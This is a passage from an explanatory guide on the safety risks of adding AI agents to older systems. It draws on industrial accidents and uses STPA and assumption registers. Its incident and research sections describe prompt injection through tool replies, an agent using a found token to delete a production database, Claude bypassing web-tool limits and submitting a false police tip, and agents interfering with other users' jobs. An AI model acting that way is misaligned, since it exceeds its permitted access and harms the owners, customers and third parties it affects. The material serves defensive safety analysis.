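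Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The main tool for monitoring risk relied entirely on people, who had to remember the limits because the screen did not display them. One account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.

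Knight had reviewed its safeguards the year before. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that fault but did not investigate what else could send wrong orders. The company paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on market access.

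### How to recover the assumptions

An old system's original design documents can help identify its assumptions, but they make a poor starting point. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that safety cases for old military equipment were often "elaborate archaeological exercises" in decades-old paperwork. They described each machine as its designers had intended it and ignored its age. He agreed with two specialists at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that trying to reconstruct the safety case someone should have written at the start does more harm than good. They recommended starting with the system in operation, where the risks appear, and identifying its hazards and the controls on them.

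An organisation can then ask, for each safeguard, what must be true for it to work. This differs from Knight's review, because a test can confirm that a relief valve opens at the right pressure without anyone considering where the released fuel goes.

Design documents can answer some of these questions, such as how many users or commands the designers expected. Interviews with operators and maintenance staff show what has changed since. Staff may know that an alarm is usually false, or that one experienced colleague checks the schedule every Friday. Haddon-Cave found that no one at the Nimrods' home base took part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

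Logs can correct what people remember. If five years of records contain no hour with more than four pump starts, nobody knows from experience what ten in an hour would do. Reviewing past incidents and near misses can show what stopped each one from getting worse. Often a person noticed something odd, so that person was a safeguard even if no document mentions it.

The results go into an assumption register, a table with one row for each assumption. Each row states the assumption, the safeguard that relies on it, how the addition could make it false, and how to check it. For the Nimrod, one assumption would have been that vented fuel falls clear of the aircraft. The relief valve relied on this, and refuelling in flight could make it false. The check would have been a flight test to see where vented fuel went.

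A check has to be something that can fail, so "staff will be careful" does not count. Any system depends on an endless number of conditions, so the register only needs to list those that support a safeguard and that the added AI could plausibly change. It will still miss some, particularly if the people who fill it in have never worked with the host system.

### Assumptions that AI agents tend to break

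Some assumptions deserve a place in almost any register for an AI agent, because designers of older systems could usually rely on them.

| Assumption | Safeguard that may rest on it | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Users act at human speed | Monitoring by staff, daily reviews | It can take hundreds of actions before anyone looks |
| A login stands for one accountable person | Audit records, separate approval | It may use one person's login, or several |
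| Data cannot give orders | Free-text fields open to many people | It may follow instructions in text that it reads |
| Callers know what a command does | Training instead of confirmation steps | It may guess from the command's name |
| Obscure files stay unread | Loose permissions on old folders | It can search everything its account can open |
| Errors are independent | A second check | Copies of one model may make the same mistake |

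Knight's loss, which predates AI agents, is an example of the first problem. Senior staff saw an unusual position growing as soon as the market opened but could not find its source quickly enough. An agent slower than a trading program can cause similar trouble, because it can work through the night and a company can run many copies at once.

Older software often identifies people only by their accounts. If an agent uses a technician's login, the system will record the agent's actions as the technician's. Many systems also require one person to request an action and another to approve it, but they enforce this only by comparing the two account names. An agent with access to both accounts can therefore approve its own requests.

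Prompt injection breaks the assumption that data can't act as instructions. Conventional work-order software stores a technician's note and displays it later, and unless the software has a flaw, nothing in the note can make it do anything else. An agent reads the note through the same channel as its instructions. Developers train models to prioritize the right instructions, but this is a learned tendency that doesn't guarantee the agent will ignore instructions in the note.

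*We Should Identify and Mitigate Third-Party Safety Risks in MCP-Powered Agent Systems* (Fang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this danger with outside services that agents can call. The researchers placed hostile text in the services' descriptions or replies and tried six kinds of attack on agents built from eight models. Every agent was vulnerable to at least one. When asked to identify malicious services, the models caught all the undisguised attacks but missed some of the disguised ones. Having another model extract only the useful information from a reply generally helped, but it did not stop every attack. The newer models that have since replaced those in the study may resist better, but a host system designed on the assumption that notes are harmless depends on the agent resisting every time.

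Old software often has few warnings because its designers assumed that callers would understand the commands. Suppose a command called "reset" clears an alarm and also erases its history. Trained operators know this, and a programmer connecting another system can read the manual. An agent may have only the command's name and a one-line description, so it could erase the history without knowing.

Old folders often have loose permissions that nobody notices because searching the folders is so tedious. A file of passwords from 2009 may be open to every employee and still be fairly safe because it is hard to find among 40,000 others. An agent looking for a way to finish its task can search them all in minutes, so the file loses that protection even though its permissions haven't changed.

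Suppose one person gets one work order in a hundred wrong, and a second person checks the orders and misses one in a hundred of the faulty ones. About one order in 10,000 then goes out wrong, or five a year for a company that issues 50,000 a year. If the same model both writes and checks the orders, it may misread an ambiguous note the same way twice. In the worst case, the check catches nothing and 500 faulty orders go out each year. Using a different model for the check may help, but the company would have to measure how often the two models make the same mistakes.

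### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a more exact way to describe how parts of a system rely on one another. Each part has a contract, under which it guarantees *G* if assumption *A* holds. Two parts fit together if the first part's guarantee ensures that the second part's assumption holds. Engineers can then examine each part separately and still draw a conclusion about the combination.

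Suppose a pump motor at the invented utility overheats if it starts too often. The controller guarantees that the motor stays below its temperature limit, assuming the controller receives no more than six start commands an hour. The operators' procedure makes them wait 15 minutes between starts, so they can't send more than five in an hour. Their guarantee is stricter than the controller's assumption, so the motor is safe as long as they follow the procedure.

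If the agent takes over from the operators, it has to guarantee the 15-minute wait at least as well as they do. The utility can tell it to wait, but the agent might still treat a failed start as an error and retry at once, or lose track of the time between tasks. A simple timer between the agent and the controller could guarantee the wait, because an engineer can specify and test everything the timer does.

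*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving AI agents contracts that hold only with a certain probability. Its example is a care-home robot that a language model directs to visit three rooms. The first layer checks that the plan follows the carer's instructions and the rules, such as not disturbing residents during rest periods. The second checks that conditions in the building allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements. Each layer relies on the guarantee of the one before.

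If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three hold is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, even if their failures are related. If each probability is 99%, all three hold at least 97% of the time. An agent that handles 50,000 tasks a year could then have up to 1,500 in which at least one guarantee fails. Raising each probability to 99.99% would reduce that limit to 15.

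Such figures are hard to justify for a general-purpose model. Bensalem and colleagues observe that nobody designing the system can list all the ways an agent might fail. They also identify two other unsolved problems: an agent's past runs are not independent samples from a stable process, and the conditions of its use drift over time. Prompt injection makes this worse because an attacker chooses the input. A success rate on ordinary tasks is little evidence of how the agent will handle text written to make it fail.

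They also argue that a safe design needs at least three separately certified layers, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. That argument depends on their division of safety into three kinds, and they sketch the design without demonstrating it in service. The utility can use contracts without deciding whether they are right. It needs to know which guarantees people used to provide to the host system, and which of those a model is now expected to provide.

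### Four rows for the water utility

The following entries apply to the later stages of the invented utility's plan, in which the agent writes work orders and changes pump settings.

| Assumption | Safeguard that rests on it | How the agent could break it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends more than six start commands an hour | The controller's protection against overheating | It retries a failed start several times in a minute | Send seven start commands within an hour to a spare controller, with no motor attached, and see whether anything blocks the seventh |
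| Whoever reads a note will question a strange instruction in it | The dispatcher's judgement before a crew goes out | It follows a command in a contractor's note | Put harmless instructions in test notes, in many different wordings, and see whether it follows any |
| Different people request and approve a work order | The software's comparison of two logins | It has access to a planner's login and a supervisor's | List every account it can use, then try to request and approve one order with them |
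| One planner sees the whole week's work | The standby pump, which takes over if the main pump stops | It handles two orders separately and schedules both pumps for the same morning | Enter both orders in a test copy of the software and see whether anything blocks the second |

Some of these checks are more conclusive than others. If the seventh start command goes through, the utility knows for certain that the motor depended on operators to wait between starts, and it can fit a timer. If the agent ignores every test instruction, it could still follow the next one, so the utility should not rely on that result to protect a pump.

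The second row matters even when the agent only reads records, because a planted instruction could change the answer it gives to an operator. The fourth row may take the most work, because software from 2006 may not record which pump is the standby for which, and the planner who knows may never have had to explain it.

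## Trace everything the addition touches

To fill in an assumption register, the utility has to know which parts of the old system its agent can affect. The work-order software the agent writes to is an obvious one, but it is easy to miss a server that stores the plant's alarms and slows down when the agent searches it. These parts make up the affected area, which is every part of the host system whose behaviour or safety evidence the change may alter.

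### How to search

The search starts with the intended interfaces, meaning every cable, data feed, login and command that the addition needs to do its job. These are the easiest to find because the supplier has to know about them to make the installation work.

Two parts that exchange no messages can still affect each other through shared resources if they draw on the same limited supply, sit in the same space or depend on the same person.

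| Shared resource | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Power | What else is on this supply, and what switches it off? |
| Network | Whose messages have to wait if the addition sends a lot of data? |
| Space | What can it touch, heat, block or get caught on? |
| Data | Who else reads or changes the same records? |
| Credentials | Which other people or programs use the same account? |
| Staff attention | Which tasks will people do less carefully because of it? |

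The engineer then checks whether each step in the emergency procedures for a fire, a power cut or a cyberattack would still have the effect staff expect. Staff seldom carry out these procedures for real, so a change that undermines one can go unnoticed for years.

Each newly found part has its own connections, shared resources and emergency procedures, so it goes through the same steps. The search ends when a full round adds no new parts.

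The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, which advised the FAA on classifying changes in July 2026, also wants the agency to publish a method of this kind. The committee proposes a "standardized, continuous, and iterative" way for applicants to identify affected areas, set the limits of those areas and check that the list is complete. Because some airworthiness rules apply very broadly, applicants would keep widening their first estimate of the affected area to account for them.

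A literal search for everything the addition touches would never end, because nearly everything in a plant shares electricity with everything else. At each boundary where the search stops, the engineer should therefore write down a reason that someone else can check, such as "The new load is 1% of what this supply can carry." Applicants also have a motive to stop too soon, because a smaller affected area leaves less to bring up to the latest rules after a significant change.

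### Swissair Flight 111

On 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva with 229 people on board. About 53 minutes later, the pilots noticed an unusual smell in the cockpit. It came from a fire spreading above the ceiling, but they attributed it to the air conditioning. They turned towards Halifax, Canada, but the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic less than 21 minutes after they first noticed the smell, killing everyone on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) set out the sequence in its *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*.

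The aircraft, an MD-11, had an entertainment network that McDonnell Douglas, its manufacturer, had not designed. Passengers could use the network to watch films, shop and gamble. According to the TSB's *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)*, the supplier, Interactive Flight Technologies, offered free installation and a share of the gambling revenue. Its background was in gaming machines, so it hired Hollingsead International to design and carry out the installation. Hollingsead hired another firm to certify the work under an STC.

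In August 1996 the certifying firm described the network to the FAA as "non-essential, non-required" and stated that the pilots' panels would not change. The label meant that the aircraft could fly safely if the screens failed, but it did not cover how the network's wiring, heat and power demand might affect the aircraft.

In an early draft of its electrical analysis, Hollingsead connected the network to the cabin buses, which are supply lines that each feed a group of electrical equipment. According to the draft, crews could switch these buses off when something went wrong. But the cabin buses couldn't supply enough power for screens at all 257 seats, so Hollingsead moved four of the network's six power supply units to AC Bus 2, which the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-11 Swissair Flight 111, HB-IWF* calls an essential bus.

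Hollingsead did not consider how the move would affect the emergency procedures. When MD-11 pilots could not identify a source of smoke, their checklist had them turn off the CABIN BUS switch. The TSB's *Electrical system* lists what this cut off, including the galleys, the cabin lights and some of the fans. Under the original design, the switch would also have cut off the entertainment network. After the move, the network stayed on, and the TSB believed the pilots did not know this. The FAA thinks the new arrangement would have been acceptable with either a separate switch or a relay linked to the cabin-bus switch.

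Several people came close to noticing the problem. The contract between the supplier and Hollingsead left the airline to define how the network would connect to the aircraft's power. Swissair's specification did not cover this, and the TSB found no record that either firm had specifically asked about it. Swissair's maintenance company had specified a master on/off switch in the cabin, but nobody fitted one. The supplier preferred to control the network through software, and it faced penalties under its contract whenever passengers could not use the system. The certifying firm worried about the missing switch in September 1996 but left no record of pursuing it.

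Swissair insisted that pilots have a way to shut the screens down, and they could do so by pulling a small circuit breaker in the cockpit. But the power supply units stayed live unless the crew also pulled a separate breaker for each one. In February 1997, Swissair told pilots in a bulletin that the network "should not have any impact in our cockpit work". A month later, according to the TSB, it issued another bulletin telling them to change the air-conditioning setting if the cabin got too warm, because the network gave off more heat than expected.

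Before approving the network, the certifying firm tested it only for electromagnetic interference and for the effects of its own failure. Because the network counted as non-essential, nobody quantitatively analysed how it fitted into the rest of the aircraft. The FAA notes that such an analysis would have covered how electrical loads are shed in an emergency. A simpler check would have been to turn off the cabin-bus switch on the ground and see whether the network lost power.

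Even after the crash, specialists made the same mistake. On 16 October 1998, four of them spent about four hours reviewing the approval for the FAA. The investigators had specifically asked whether the network was on a cabin bus. The reviewers said it was, and therefore concluded that the installation complied with the rules. The FAA corrected the error in early November, according to the TSB. People who know how a system is supposed to work can read its documents and still assume the usual arrangement, so at least some of the tracing has to be done on the equipment itself.

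### What caused the Swissair fire

The power-supply flaw was real, but the TSB did not blame it for the accident in its final report. The TSB concluded that the fire most likely started when electricity arced from a damaged wire, and that flammable insulation then spread it. One wire from the entertainment network had arced near where the fire probably began. The investigators thought this arc was likely associated with the start of the fire, but could not determine whether it came first.

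In its final report, the TSB listed the entertainment network's power supply separately, under risks, and stated that it had established no link between the way the network was connected to the aircraft's power and the start or spread of the fire. According to the FAA's account, the TSB believed that arcing in the entertainment wires did ignite the insulation. The final report is more cautious and should take precedence.

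The timing also makes it doubtful that a working switch would have saved the aircraft. The pilots turned off the cabin buses about 13 minutes after the first smell, and 24 seconds later the flight recorder began to register a series of system failures. The TSB found that even from the first smell, the pilots had too little time to land at Halifax before the fire made a safe landing impossible.

Inspectors later examined other MD-11s and other types of aircraft and found that many entertainment systems had power supply flaws similar to Swissair's. The FAA reports that many airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders to correct a fault, required circuit changes so that pilots could switch the systems off.

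### A harness and a replacement part

An addition can affect a host system it has no connection to. On 11 March 2018, five passengers flew over New York in a helicopter with its doors removed or locked open so they could take photographs. Each wore a workplace safety harness tethered to the cabin to prevent a fall. *Inadvertent Activation of the Fuel Shutoff Lever, Subsequent Loss of Engine Power*, from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the loose end of the front passenger's tether caught on a floor-mounted lever and shut off the fuel. The pilot landed on the East River, but the emergency floats inflated only partly and the helicopter rolled over. The pilot, who wore only the standard restraint, got out, but the five passengers could not free themselves and drowned.

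The search described above would have identified the harness on two grounds, because it shared space with the fuel lever and changed what passengers had to do to escape. The NTSB considered the danger of tethered passengers near vital controls foreseeable. According to the full NTSB report, the rules under which the helicopter was approved did not require the lever to be protected from interference by passengers. After the accident, the FAA introduced an approval process for such harnesses, but the NTSB judged it inadequate because it concentrated on how the harness releases and gave no guidance on checking the harness in a particular helicopter.

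Replacing a part can be as dangerous as adding one. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metrorail train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) records that nine people died and emergency services took 52 to hospital.

The railway used track circuits to locate trains. A transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver, and a train's wheels and axles short-circuit it. When the receiver stops getting the signal, the control system treats that section of track as occupied. Five days before the accident, workers had replaced an impedance bond, a device that connects the signalling equipment to the rails. The new bond was made by a different manufacturer than the older electronic modules beside it and needed higher transmitter power.

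The older modules had developed a fault called parasitic oscillation, which produced a false signal. Railway Age's *Metrorail signal failure prompts NTSB safety recommendations* explains that this signal reached the receiver by an unintended path that bypassed the rails. The receiver could not distinguish it from a valid signal, so the track appeared empty even with a train on it. According to the NTSB synopsis quoted by IEEE Spectrum, this had been happening since workers raised the power. The control system therefore failed to send the second train the speed commands needed to keep it at a safe distance.

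The higher power was within the equipment's design limits. According to the NTSB's findings, reproduced in *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, it would have done no harm if the older modules had not been oscillating. An engineer who compared the new bond with the specifications would have found nothing wrong, because the specifications described modules in good condition. After two near-collisions in 2005, the railway developed a better test that would have identified the faulty circuit, but never adopted it across the system.

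### Why nobody can check every combination

Suppose an engineer adds one part to a system that has 40. The new part forms 40 pairs, one with each existing part, and 780 combinations with two existing parts (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Examining these combinations for an hour each would take one engineer about five months. There are another 9,880 combinations with three existing parts.

Checking only pairs would be manageable, but it would miss problems like the one at Fort Totten, which arose only when a new bond, a higher power setting and a faulty old module were combined. Swissair's power flaw also involved three elements: the network, AC Bus 2 and the smoke checklist. The network worked properly on AC Bus 2, and the checklist still switched off the cabin buses.

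Sorting the parts by what they share makes the search much smaller. If the addition shares a resource with only eight of the 40 parts, it forms eight pairs and 28 three-way combinations with them, which a small team could examine in a week. Parts that the addition affects only indirectly should turn up in later rounds. This method can still miss important interactions that involve nothing on the list. The false signal at Fort Totten took a path nobody had intended, so engineers also need to look for faults in the old parts before they rely on the original drawings.

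### When several additions meet

Owners often approve additions one at a time, assuming the rest of the system will stay the same. The Swissair network was one of four additions, each with its own STC, that the airline was installing in the same cabin refit. The first version of the network's approval required a seating layout that a separate STC would cover, but the TSB found "TBD" in place of that certificate's number. Four additions form six pairs that could conflict, and no single application has to cover any of those pairs. The investigators did not blame the accident on a conflict among the four.

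The accident aircraft also had a 241-seat layout that did not appear in the network's certification documents. Revenue had been disappointing, so the airline had limited the network to first and business class, and only 61 seats had screens. The move to AC Bus 2 had been necessary to supply 257 screens, but nobody updated the electrical analysis for the smaller number.

AI agents can interact in the same way when different departments connect them to one host. Even copies of a single model behave differently together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below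 $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

A single agent wrote some of the programs, and teams wrote the others, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers. With three of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases that was 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was largest with Mythos Preview, the most capable model. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others lost 12 to 17. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, would therefore have been a poor guide to how a team performed elsewhere.

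Much of the difference came from what the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage, although they explained the recommender results less well. Two of Swissair's contractors behaved similarly when they left the airline to define the power connection.

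Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help the teams. The best remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. The study used only Anthropic's models and only tasks with a built-in conflict, so the size of the gap may differ in other systems. But the study gives the owner of a host system a good reason to make someone responsible for the combination before approving a second agent.

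Departments that buy agents separately also give them different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with separate agents for each user, in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A coordinator based on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents based on the same model achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not.

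Larger groups had more agents that did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an owner who measured only total output would have seen an improvement.

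Which remedy worked depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead complete a shared food order or booking made almost no difference. The agent completing the order had often not read a message waiting for it. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they only reran them. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore do not always do worse, but a fix that worked in one host system needs to be tested again in the next.

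Agents can also interfere with each other because they react identically to the same information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a choice of roads. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

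In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents made better use of two shared services when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same number. A forecast or alert that several agents read therefore counts as a shared resource, along with power and credentials.

### Tracing the water utility's agent

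Suppose the invented utility is about to let its agent change pump settings. The agent is meant to connect to the work-order software and the 1998 control system. The supplier planned to reach the control system through the office network, but found the network too slow and installed a mobile connection in the control room instead.

The equipment for this connection shares a backup battery with the control system. The battery stores 800 watt-hours and lasts about four hours in a power cut with the old equipment, which draws 200 watts. The new equipment draws another 50 watts, which shortens this to about three hours and twelve minutes. The control system is still within its limits, so reviewers who stopped tracing effects here might accept the loss.

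In the next round, the utility checks what else depends on the battery and finds the radio that staff use to direct repair crews. Under the procedure for a long power cut, crews expect four hours of radio contact, so the utility needs a larger battery or a new procedure.

The procedure for responding to a cyberattack has a more serious flaw. Its first step is to unplug the cable between the office network and the plant, which used to cut off everything outside the control room. The agent now has another way in, so it could keep changing pump settings after staff believed they had isolated the plant. The utility can test this by unplugging the cable during a quiet period and checking whether the agent can still read a pump's status.

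Some months later, the customer service department adds its own agent, which turns complaints into notes in the work-order software. This causes no trouble on an ordinary day. But when a water main bursts, 200 households complain within an hour, and the maintenance agent may treat the resulting notes as 200 separate faults and send every available crew to the same street. This could happen even if each agent had passed its own tests. The utility can find the problem in advance only if it counts the first agent as part of the host system when it traces what the second one touches.

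## Analyse the hazards of an AI agent in business software

Tracing gives the utility a list of what its agent can reach. The utility then has to work out how the agent could do harm through each item, and other companies' failures are a good place to start. The public record of these failures is short, and much of it comes from firms with a stake in how people interpret it.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live data. The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

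The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. It needed an API token, a kind of password that lets programs send commands directly, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage volumes. A single command took nine seconds to delete the production data and the backups stored with it. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of the data.

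Crane wrote this before he knew the outcome. Railway soon recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), which reproduces his 27 April message announcing the recovery. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on what the agent did but differs on the tokens and the backups.

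Crane says that every Railway token gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the token page did not make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not which actions it can take there, which is the limit Crane wanted. A token confined to PocketOS's production project might still have been able to delete the production data.

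Crane believed the backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on screen, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. The recovery supports Railway's account, although Crane had no way to know this at the time.

Railway already kept a volume's data for 48 hours after a customer deleted it through the web dashboard, but this safeguard did not cover commands sent through the API, including the one the agent used. Railway's staff knew about the gap. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway extended the delay to the API only after the incident, announcing the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026)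 as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent".

Crane also asked the agent to explain the deletion. It wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected, and it listed the rules it had broken. This confession, as Crane calls it, is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer whether or not the answer is true. The order of the agent's actions is better evidence, because it shows that the agent went outside its task to get past an obstacle.

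### Three other cases

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to manage internal requests and records. In January 2026 it disclosed a flaw that let someone with no login impersonate a user and do anything that user was allowed to do. MITRE's official entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists ServiceNow's AI agents and the interface to its chatbot among the affected products. ServiceNow had patched most of its hosted systems on 30 October 2025, and The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

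A weak identity check on a chatbot that only answers questions exposes whatever the chatbot can read. If the chatbot can also start agents, the check has to protect every action those agents can take, though its designers may never have intended it to.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a different kind of failure, in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company switched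 off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until new monitoring proves reliable.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was about an unsolved murder, and the agent filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form to indicate that it might have information. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

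The largest loss was a theft on 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report. In June, an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they offered one of those colleagues a job at a fake company, and after several interviews they got him to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and began emptying the wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies it.

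People disagree about how much AI mattered in the Binance hack. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames staff who let AI write their programs. Ori Segal, who runs a security firm, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element. The other steps, he said, included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an over-broad permission, and "None of it required a model".

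The order of events fits Segal's view better. The attackers controlled an engineer's computer before they used the AI tool, and they stole the money with a script. The tool seems to have helped them spread from one computer to two more, but they might have done that without it. A company analysing its own agent should still note that a tool built for staff also works for anyone who takes over a staff member's computer.

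### How often agents cause damage

Case reports show what can happen but not how often. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that links news articles to AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* shows the limits of collecting data this way. The AI-written summary lists significant data loss but does not mention the recovery. It also describes a 30-hour outage, whereas Crane's post says he had been waiting 30 hours to hear whether recovery was possible. Press coverage also favours dramatic failures and misses those that companies don't disclose.

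Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so a high number helps its business. Even a perfect count would not give a failure rate without data on how many agents were running and how much work they did.

Anthropic has published one incident count with a known total. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which models being tested on cybersecurity tasks reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but this rate is of little use for estimating the risk from an agent working in a company's records. Anthropic searched its own transcripts for one severe kind of event, and many of them may have given the model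 no opportunity to cause it. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report on milder cases gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed.

These sources can help the utility decide what questions to ask about its own agent, but none of them gives a failure rate for it.

### How STPA works

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by asking what happens when a part breaks. That approach would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because nothing broke. The token was valid, and Railway's system carried out the command as designed.

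System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, looks at commands instead. It treats safety as a matter of control. A person or a machine gives commands, receives information about their effect, and can give the wrong command for the situation even when every part is working. The analysis has five elements:

1. Losses are outcomes that the owner is not willing to accept. For PocketOS, one would be customers losing their bookings.
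2. Hazards are states of the system that can lead to a loss, such as production data with no recoverable copy.
3. The control structure is a diagram of who can command what, and what information comes back. Crane's staff instruct the agent, the agent sends commands to Railway, and Railway changes the stored data.
4. Unsafe control actions are commands that create a hazard in a particular situation. Deleting a volume is routine if it holds test data and unsafe if it holds the only copy of live data.
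5. Causal scenarios explain how an unsafe command could come about, or how a safe one could go wrong on its way to the equipment.

The control structure diagram for an AI agent has to show the agent's authority, which includes any credentials it can find. It is easy to get this wrong by drawing only the agent's job. If PocketOS had done that, its diagram would have shown an agent changing things in staging, with no line to the production data. The diagram also needs a separate line for every route to the same command. Railway had two routes to deletion, and the 48-hour delay protected only one of them.

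Analysts using STPA pay special attention to a controller's assumptions about the system it controls. A thermostat relies on a single temperature reading, which an engineer can check. An agent's assumptions come from its training and from the instructions, files and replies it has received during the task, so they can differ from one run to the next. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Analysts cannot easily inspect an agent's assumptions, but they can inspect the information it receives.

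### Working through the utility's work orders

At the work-order stage, the invented utility's agent reads alarms, pump readings and notes, and writes orders that send crews to sites. It has no connection to the pump controls. The losses that matter most are injury to a worker and an interruption in the supply of safe water. Three hazards could lead to them:

- a pump can start while somebody is working on it
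- a site has no working pump
- a pump with a dangerous fault keeps running.

In the control structure, planners give the agent its tasks, and the agent issues, reschedules and closes work orders. A dispatcher passes the orders to crews, who disconnect, repair and reconnect the pumps. Operators in the control room can start and stop the same pumps. Crews and operators learn what the other group is doing largely from the work-order software, so an agent's mistake in an order can mislead both.

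The next step is to check each command for four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows this check for one command, an order to take a pump out of service.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Resulting hazard | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent mistakes a serious vibration alarm for a repeat of an old complaint and issues no order | A pump with a dangerous fault keeps running | A conventional program compares serious alarms with open orders every 15 minutes and alerts a planner to any alarm without an order |
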